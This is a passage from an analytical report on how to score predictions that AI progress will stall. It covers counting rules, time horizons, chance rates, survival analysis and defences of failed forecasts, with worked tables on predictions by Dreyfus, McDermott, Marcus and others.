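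Counting people requires a rule for scoring someone who is sometimes right. If the prolific author makes the claim a 61st time and it comes true, counting everyone with at least one success as right gives a rate of 4/10, or 40%. This rewards people for repeating themselves until they are right. It is fairer to score each person by the share of their claims that came true. The author then scores 1/61, and the rate is (3 + 1/61)/10, which is still about 30%.

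A repeated claim counts as a new prediction when it can fail separately from the earlier one. Someone who predicts a crash by 2024 and then another by 2026 has made two predictions, but reprinting an undated warning doesn't add a second.

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, an apparently machine-compiled timeline, has two versions. One counts every statement and has 44 failed predictions by 30 people, including six by Elon Musk. The other allows one prediction per person and has 23. Musk's share falls from 14% to 4%, but nearly all the predictions in both versions are too optimistic. Like Grady, Keenable includes only failures, so neither version can give a hit rate.

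### The worked list by person and by era

The next table counts the worked list again, using its generous verdicts. The counts are original to this report and only an illustration. Co-authors count together as one person, all of Hubert Dreyfus's predictions count as one, and so do all of Marcus's. The table omits Allen and Greaves's prediction because it is still open.

| What a scorer counts | Hits | Number scored | Hit rate | 95% Wilson interval |
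| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every prediction | 8 | 16 | 50% | 28% to 72% |
| Each person once | 6 | 12 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| Predictions from 1960 to 1973 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 57% to 100% |
| Predictions from 1984 to 1992 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 44% to 100% |
| Predictions from 2018 to 2024 | 0 | 8 | 0% | 0% to 32% |

Counting each person once leaves the rate at 50%, but only by coincidence, because Dreyfus's three hits become one hit and Marcus's three misses become one miss. Combining only Marcus's misses would give 8/14, or 57%, and combining only Dreyfus's hits would give 6/14, or 43%.

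The split by era matters much more, because the overall rate depends entirely on how many predictions the scorer takes from each period. If the pattern held in other samples, a history book with eight early predictions and two recent ones would give 80%, while an internet search that found eight early and 92 recent predictions would give 8%. Weighting the three eras equally gives 67%.

If the list were a random sample, the difference between the eras would be too large to attribute to chance. But the list isn't random, and people have had decades to forget the early misses and less time to forget the recent ones. Adding Taube's argument as a miss and Shannon's forecast as a hit would change the earliest era's rate to 6/7, or 86%, so closing the gap would take many more forgotten misses.

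Part of the difference between the eras also comes from the scoring rules. Only one early prediction and one recent one qualify under the strict rules, and both were wrong, so the difference disappears.

### A sample that would avoid these faults

A better study would choose its documents before anyone knew which predictions were in them. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) did this for other subjects. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy selected 17 documents, including *Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report to the Club of Rome. Analysts extracted 769 forecasts from 16 of them, and the other had no original forecasts. They looked for two independent sources for each outcome, had a senior analyst check the work, and recorded how much interpretation each verdict had needed.

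In a study that Muehlhauser commissioned for Open Philanthropy, researchers could judge the outcome of only 435 of the 761 forecasts that were clear enough to assess, or 57%. If scorers could likewise judge only 57 of 100 stall predictions and found that 20 had come true, they would report a rate of 35%, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 20% to 63%. Muehlhauser found the study's results difficult to learn from.

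To collect stall predictions, the organisers could take the same number of documents from every five-year period since 1960, so that quiet years are covered as fully as booms. The documents might be conference speeches, funders' reports, and articles from a few newspapers and science magazines. Any searches would have to include older terms such as "pattern recognition" and "expert systems".

Readers would extract every forecast about the pace of AI progress, including forecasts that it would continue. Collectors tend to miss one side of a disagreement. For example, Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, but AI Impacts noticed that the MIRI dataset included a prediction by Kurzweil and none by Kapor. Including both sides would let a scorer compare sceptics and optimists writing in the same year. Readers would also record who made each forecast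 and mark restatements of earlier forecasts, so that anyone could calculate the rate per statement, per person or by era.

The organisers should write the scoring rules before they collect any predictions. Metaculus warns that once the results are known, it is usually possible to find a scoring method that supports the outcome you prefer. This is a risk with old predictions because everyone already knows roughly how things turned out. The organisers can reduce this risk by having people who haven't seen the predictions write the rules, and by hiding the predictors' names from the scorers.

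A regular survey would be a simpler source for future predictions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) collected forecasts from 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and checked whether the people who replied were unusual. Surveys also reach people who have nothing surprising to say and would never write an article. If someone asked a similar group every year from 2027 whether AI would stall within five years, scorers could judge the first answers in 2032.

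## How the time allowed for a prediction to come true changes the rate

Twelve of the 17 predictions on the worked list have no definite deadline. Their authors wrote "near", "soon" or "foreseeable", or mentioned no time at all. Some of this is caution, but sceptics can often argue why an obstacle will stop progress while having little idea when. Piekniewski admitted this when he compared an AI winter to a stock-market crash. Whoever scores these predictions therefore has to choose a deadline.

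A prediction without a deadline can come true but can't fail. In *CONFIRMED*, Marcus wrote that he had warned for years that scaling "would not continue forever". He will have been right whether scaling stops working in 2027 or in 2080, and he can't be proved wrong before then. A collection of such predictions would contain no misses, so the hit rate among its resolved predictions would be 100% as soon as one came true.

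### The chance rate

A longer horizon also makes it easier to be right by luck. Suppose downturns begin at random, at an average rate of r per year, and a scorer allows h years. Divide the h years into n short periods of equal length. The chance that a downturn begins in any one period is about rh/n, so the chance that none begins in any of them is (1 − rh/n)ⁿ. As the periods get shorter, this approaches exp(−rh), where exp is the exponential function. The chance of at least one downturn is therefore

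chance rate = 1 − exp(−rh)

With two downturns in 70 years, r is 2/70, or about 0.029 a year. Over ten years, rh is 0.286 and exp(−0.286) is 0.75, so the chance rate is 25%. The table also shows the figures for three downturns, for readers who would count another, such as the end of American translation funding after 1966.

| Downturns in 70 years | 2 years allowed | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
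| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 6% | 13% | 25% | 44% |
| Three | 8% | 19% | 35% | 58% |

A sceptic with a 25% hit rate at ten years has therefore done no better than someone who picked dates out of a hat. The same hit rate at two years would be more than four times the chance rate. If 16 independent predictions included four hits, luck alone would do at least that well about 59% of the time at ten years, but only about 1% of the time at two. (The true rate of downturns could be several times higher or lower than 2/70, so these figures are rough.)

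Most people misjudge how the chance of an event grows with time. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war. Over a century, the chance of at least one war is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Some people add up the yearly chances and get 100%, while others give an answer close to 1%. Underestimating is more common, and it would make a warning that comes true after twenty years look more impressive than it is.

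The formula assumes that downturns are independent and equally likely in every year. One way to check it without those assumptions is to imagine someone who predicted a downturn every January from 1957. If the two downturns began in 1974 and 1987, this person would have been right 6% of the time if each prediction had two years to come true, 15% with five years, 33% with ten and 61% with twenty. These figures count only predictions whose time is up by the end of 2026.

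The longer-horizon figures are higher than the formula's because both downturns came early. A twenty-year horizon leaves out every January after 2007, and there has been no downturn in those years so far. Whether a prediction came true also depended heavily on when it was made, however good the arguments for it were. A ten-year prediction of a downturn would have come true if made in 20 of the 23 Januaries from 1965 to 1987, but in none from 1988 to 2017.

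Predictions made during a downturn need to be scored differently. Someone who wrote in 1989 that an AI winter was coming was describing the present, so the scorer should ask how long that person expected it to last. The denominator of r should also exclude downturn years, because a new downturn can't begin while one is under way. If the two downturns lasted twenty years in total, r rises to 2/50 and the ten-year chance rate to 33%.

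A constant rate isn't the only neutral assumption. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* proposes Lindy's law, which holds that a process nobody understands will last, on average, about as long again as it already has. In one version, the chance that a trend T years old ends within the next h years is

h / (T + h)

If AI's present trend began in 2019, T is 7, and Lindy's law gives a 2/9 (22%) chance that the trend ends within two years and a 10/17 (59%) chance that it ends within ten. If the trend began with AlexNet in 2012, the ten-year figure falls to 42%. All of these are well above the constant-rate figures, so they would make it even harder for a sceptic to show skill. However, they include the chance that the trend ends by speeding up as well as by stalling.

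Some forecasters beat chance over long periods. Tetlock and colleagues re-examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 in which specialists and generalists estimated how likely certain countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. They compared each forecast with the actual frequency for the same period, so nobody got credit just for having more time. Nuclear specialists clearly beat that baseline at 10 and 25 years, but on changes to national borders, specialists did no better than generalists. The samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The design would still suit stall predictions well, because if sceptics gave a probability for each of several horizons, the scorer would not have to invent a horizon.

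### Three predictions at four horizons

The chance rate applies to predictions that something will happen, such as a funding collapse. Allowing more time can only increase the number of these that come true. It has the opposite effect on predictions that something will not happen, which include many stall predictions. Dreyfus's 1965 paper can be read as making either kind of prediction, and the table lists the two readings separately.

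| Claim | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dreyfus, 1965: little progress in chess | Miss | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| Dreyfus, 1965: no command of everyday language | Hit | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| Dreyfus, 1965, read as predicting an AI winter | Miss | Miss | Hit | Hit |
| McDermott, 1984: an AI winter | Miss | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| Marcus, 2022: scaling reaches its limits | Miss | Open until March 2027 | Open until 2032 | Open until 2042 |

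Dreyfus lost to a chess program within two years, but his claim about language held for more than fifty. If the prediction is read as a claim about funding, it is a miss in 1970, when ARPA was spending more than before, and a hit in 1975, when money was tight at the leading American laboratories. If Haigh is right that there was no general downturn in the 1970s, 1975 is a miss too. Funding was booming again by 1985, so the result for that deadline also depends on whether to count a downturn that has already ended, as the table does.

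A short horizon can make a correct warning look wrong, as with the scenario McDermott described at the AAAI-84 panel. The expert-systems boom was still going in 1986, so a scorer who allowed one year, as the State of AI Report does, or two would have marked his warning as a miss. McDermott himself had allowed five years, and by 1989 the AI winter had arrived. But if a scorer reads his scenario as a prediction that AI would stop improving, it fails at every horizon because speech recognition kept getting better.

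In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus recalls that Sam Altman ridiculed his 2022 essay a month after it appeared, when the image generator DALL-E 2 came out. A month was too short to judge the essay's claim about the limits of scaling. GPT-4, released a year after the essay, was much better evidence.

### The whole worked list

Nobody has published scores for these predictions at different horizons, so the next table is only an illustration. It uses the generous rules from the earlier recount, except that predictions without a deadline get the full 5, 10 or 20 years, even if that runs past December 2026. A later prediction of a wall counts as a hit if the stall begins before the horizon.

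| Horizon | Hits | Misses | Still open | Hit rate without open cases | Hit rate with open cases as misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 8 | 6 | 3 | 57% | 47% |
| 10 years | 8 | 3 | 6 | 73% | 47% |
| 20 years | 7 | 4 | 6 | 64% | 41% |

Excluding open cases, the rate rises from 57% to 73% when the time allowed increases from five to ten years, although no additional prediction comes true. Marcus (2018), Piekniewski, and Thompson and colleagues were all wrong at five years, but their ten-year horizons haven't ended yet, so the ten-year rate leaves them out. Allowing ten years for every prediction except Allen and Greaves's, regardless of any deadline the forecasters set, would also exclude Gates, Zitron, and Villalobos and colleagues, and the sceptics would be right in all eight remaining cases.

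Only Minsky and Papert's 1969 prediction gets a different verdict after twenty years than after ten. Their hunch that many-layered networks would prove sterile still looked right in 1979, but back-propagation had refuted it by 1989. Over a long enough period, Bar-Hillel's prediction would also change from right to wrong.

These rates can't be compared with the chance rate, because most of the hits concern a single method or subfield. Only four predictions are broad enough to compare: Dreyfus (1965), McDermott, the warning of a downturn in Marcus (2018), and Piekniewski. If a hit means that an AI winter began within the time allowed, the four have no hits within two years and one within five. One in four is about twice the five-year chance rate of 13%, but four random predictions would produce at least one hit about 44% of the time. Within ten years, Dreyfus and McDermott both count as hits,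 but ten years haven't yet passed for the two predictions from 2018.

### Unfinished cases

A 2018 prediction that is given ten years to come true can't be counted as a miss until 2028, but it can be counted as a hit as soon as a downturn begins. Leaving out predictions that are still open therefore biases the hit rate upwards. If AI funding collapsed in 2027, every open prediction of a field-wide winter would immediately count as a hit, whereas without a downturn they would all stay out of the count until their ten years ended.

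Counting a prediction as a miss before its time is up biases the rate downwards, since it may yet come true. On the worked list, the ten-year rate could end up anywhere from 8/17 (47%) to 14/17 (82%), depending on the six cases still open. A cleaner rule is to count only predictions whose full horizon has passed, and to apply that rule even to those that came true early. For a ten-year horizon, this excludes every prediction made since the end of 2016, including almost all of those about the present boom.

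Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for studies that end while some patients are still alive, makes use of the unfinished cases. In this setting, a prediction "survives" for as long as it hasn't come true. At each moment when one comes true, the scorer calculates what share of the predictions still being followed have survived, and multiplies these shares together:

share not yet true = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

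Here d is the number that come true at that moment and n is the number still being followed just before it.

Suppose there are ten predictions of a downturn. One comes true after three years and another after eight. Four more have not come true after ten years, and the last four were made only five years ago and have not come true yet. Dropping those last four gives a hit rate of 2/6, or 33%, and counting them as misses gives 2/10, or 20%. A third method counts them only for the five years they have lasted. At three years, all ten are still in the calculation and one comes true, so 9/10 have not. The four recent predictions leave the calculation at five years, so five remain at year eight, when one comes true and 4/5 have not. The share not yet true at ten years is 9/10 × 4/5, or 72%, so the estimated hit rate is 28%.

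This method assumes that recent predictions will come true at the same rate as older ones did at the same age. That is doubtful for AI because its funding and methods have changed so much. The method also treats the predictions as independent, but one crash would settle dozens of them at once.

A simpler calculation divides the number of hits by the total time spent waiting for the predictions to come true. The total wait for the four field-wide predictions was about 30 years (roughly nine for Dreyfus, three for McDermott and nearly nine each for the two from 2018). Two of them came true, which is one hit every 15 years, compared with one every 35 years for random dates. But Dreyfus was writing about what machines could do, and without him there is only one hit in about 21 years, which is too little to show skill.

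### "Early, not wrong"

People often defend a failed stall prediction by saying it was early. This can be reasonable if the prediction was that a crash will come, but not if it was that AI will hardly improve from now on. Once AI has improved a great deal, no later stall can make that prediction true. Luu quotes a friend who wondered whether Zitron's defenders expected to discover that the models of 2026 were no better than those of 2024. Some people who wrote to Luu after the article came out did believe this.

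The defence is stronger for Zitron's predictions about money. AI companies could still collapse, and their finances may be as bad as he says. But by Todd's figures, the leading companies' revenue grew about 15-fold over 2024 and 2025, so it could then fall by 90% and still be higher than at the start of 2024. A collapse like that would be a disaster for investors who bought near the top, but it wouldn't show that AI had peaked when Zitron said it had.

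A more general defence is that all exponential growth eventually flattens, so a sceptic who predicts a plateau must be right in the end. Astral Codex Ten agrees that growth flattens, citing the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. But forecasters are bad at predicting when this will happen. The United Nations has repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, and they have kept falling. In early 2026 a team from Wharton fitted curves to METR's measure of AI progress and predicted that it would flatten, but the next model released departed from their curve. Since nearly everyone accepts that growth must stop at some point, a stall prediction is informative only if it includes some claim about the date.

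Anyone who excuses a stall prediction for being early should excuse optimists' predictions on the same grounds. Luu notes that failed futurists like to say their predictions came true but took two to twenty times longer than expected. Zitron gave AI nine months to prove itself. Multiplying that by ten would move his deadline to September 2031. With the same multiplier, someone who promised in 2015 that driverless cars would arrive by 2020 would have until 2065.

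Some predictors move the date when a prediction fails. Luu cites the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who warned in 1970 that all important animal life in the sea would be extinct within ten years. Ehrlich published another book of warnings in 1990, and in 2015 said that his language would be "even more apocalyptic today". Luu points out that Kurzweil did the same with predictions of very fast progress, which he made repeatedly and which didn't come true.

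Moving the date is harmless if the scorer counts every version of the prediction. Suppose a sceptic predicts an AI winter within two years and renews the prediction each time it expires. The chance of being right at least once in twenty years is 44%, the same as for a single twenty-year prediction. But if the winter arrives in the last two years, the sceptic has made one correct prediction and nine wrong ones. Someone who remembers only the final prediction will overestimate the sceptic's ability to time a winter.

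Marcus's 2022 essay is a harder case because he has mostly changed its emphasis rather than the date. Two years after it appeared, he acknowledged "obvious and immense progress" but marked several of its claims as still pending, and said he would soften the title slightly. Nearly three years after publication, he wrote in *Five ways in which the last 3 months* that the essay had come out "too soon", meaning that people weren't ready to hear it. He added that there had been one more huge advance since 2022, and that he had been agnostic about how many there would be.

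Marcus (2026) wrote in May that the essay had not been about AI's upper limits. He cited Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as support for the essay's call for hybrid systems, because Claude Code combines a language model with conventional software.

"Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall," Gary Marcus's March 2022 essay, warned that scaling might reach its limits. If that meant language models would improve little after the essay appeared, it was wrong within a year. If it meant a stall would begin within five years, it can't be judged wrong until March 2027. The essay's case for hybrid systems becomes harder to disprove as developers add tools to their models, because a sceptic can credit any success to the tools.
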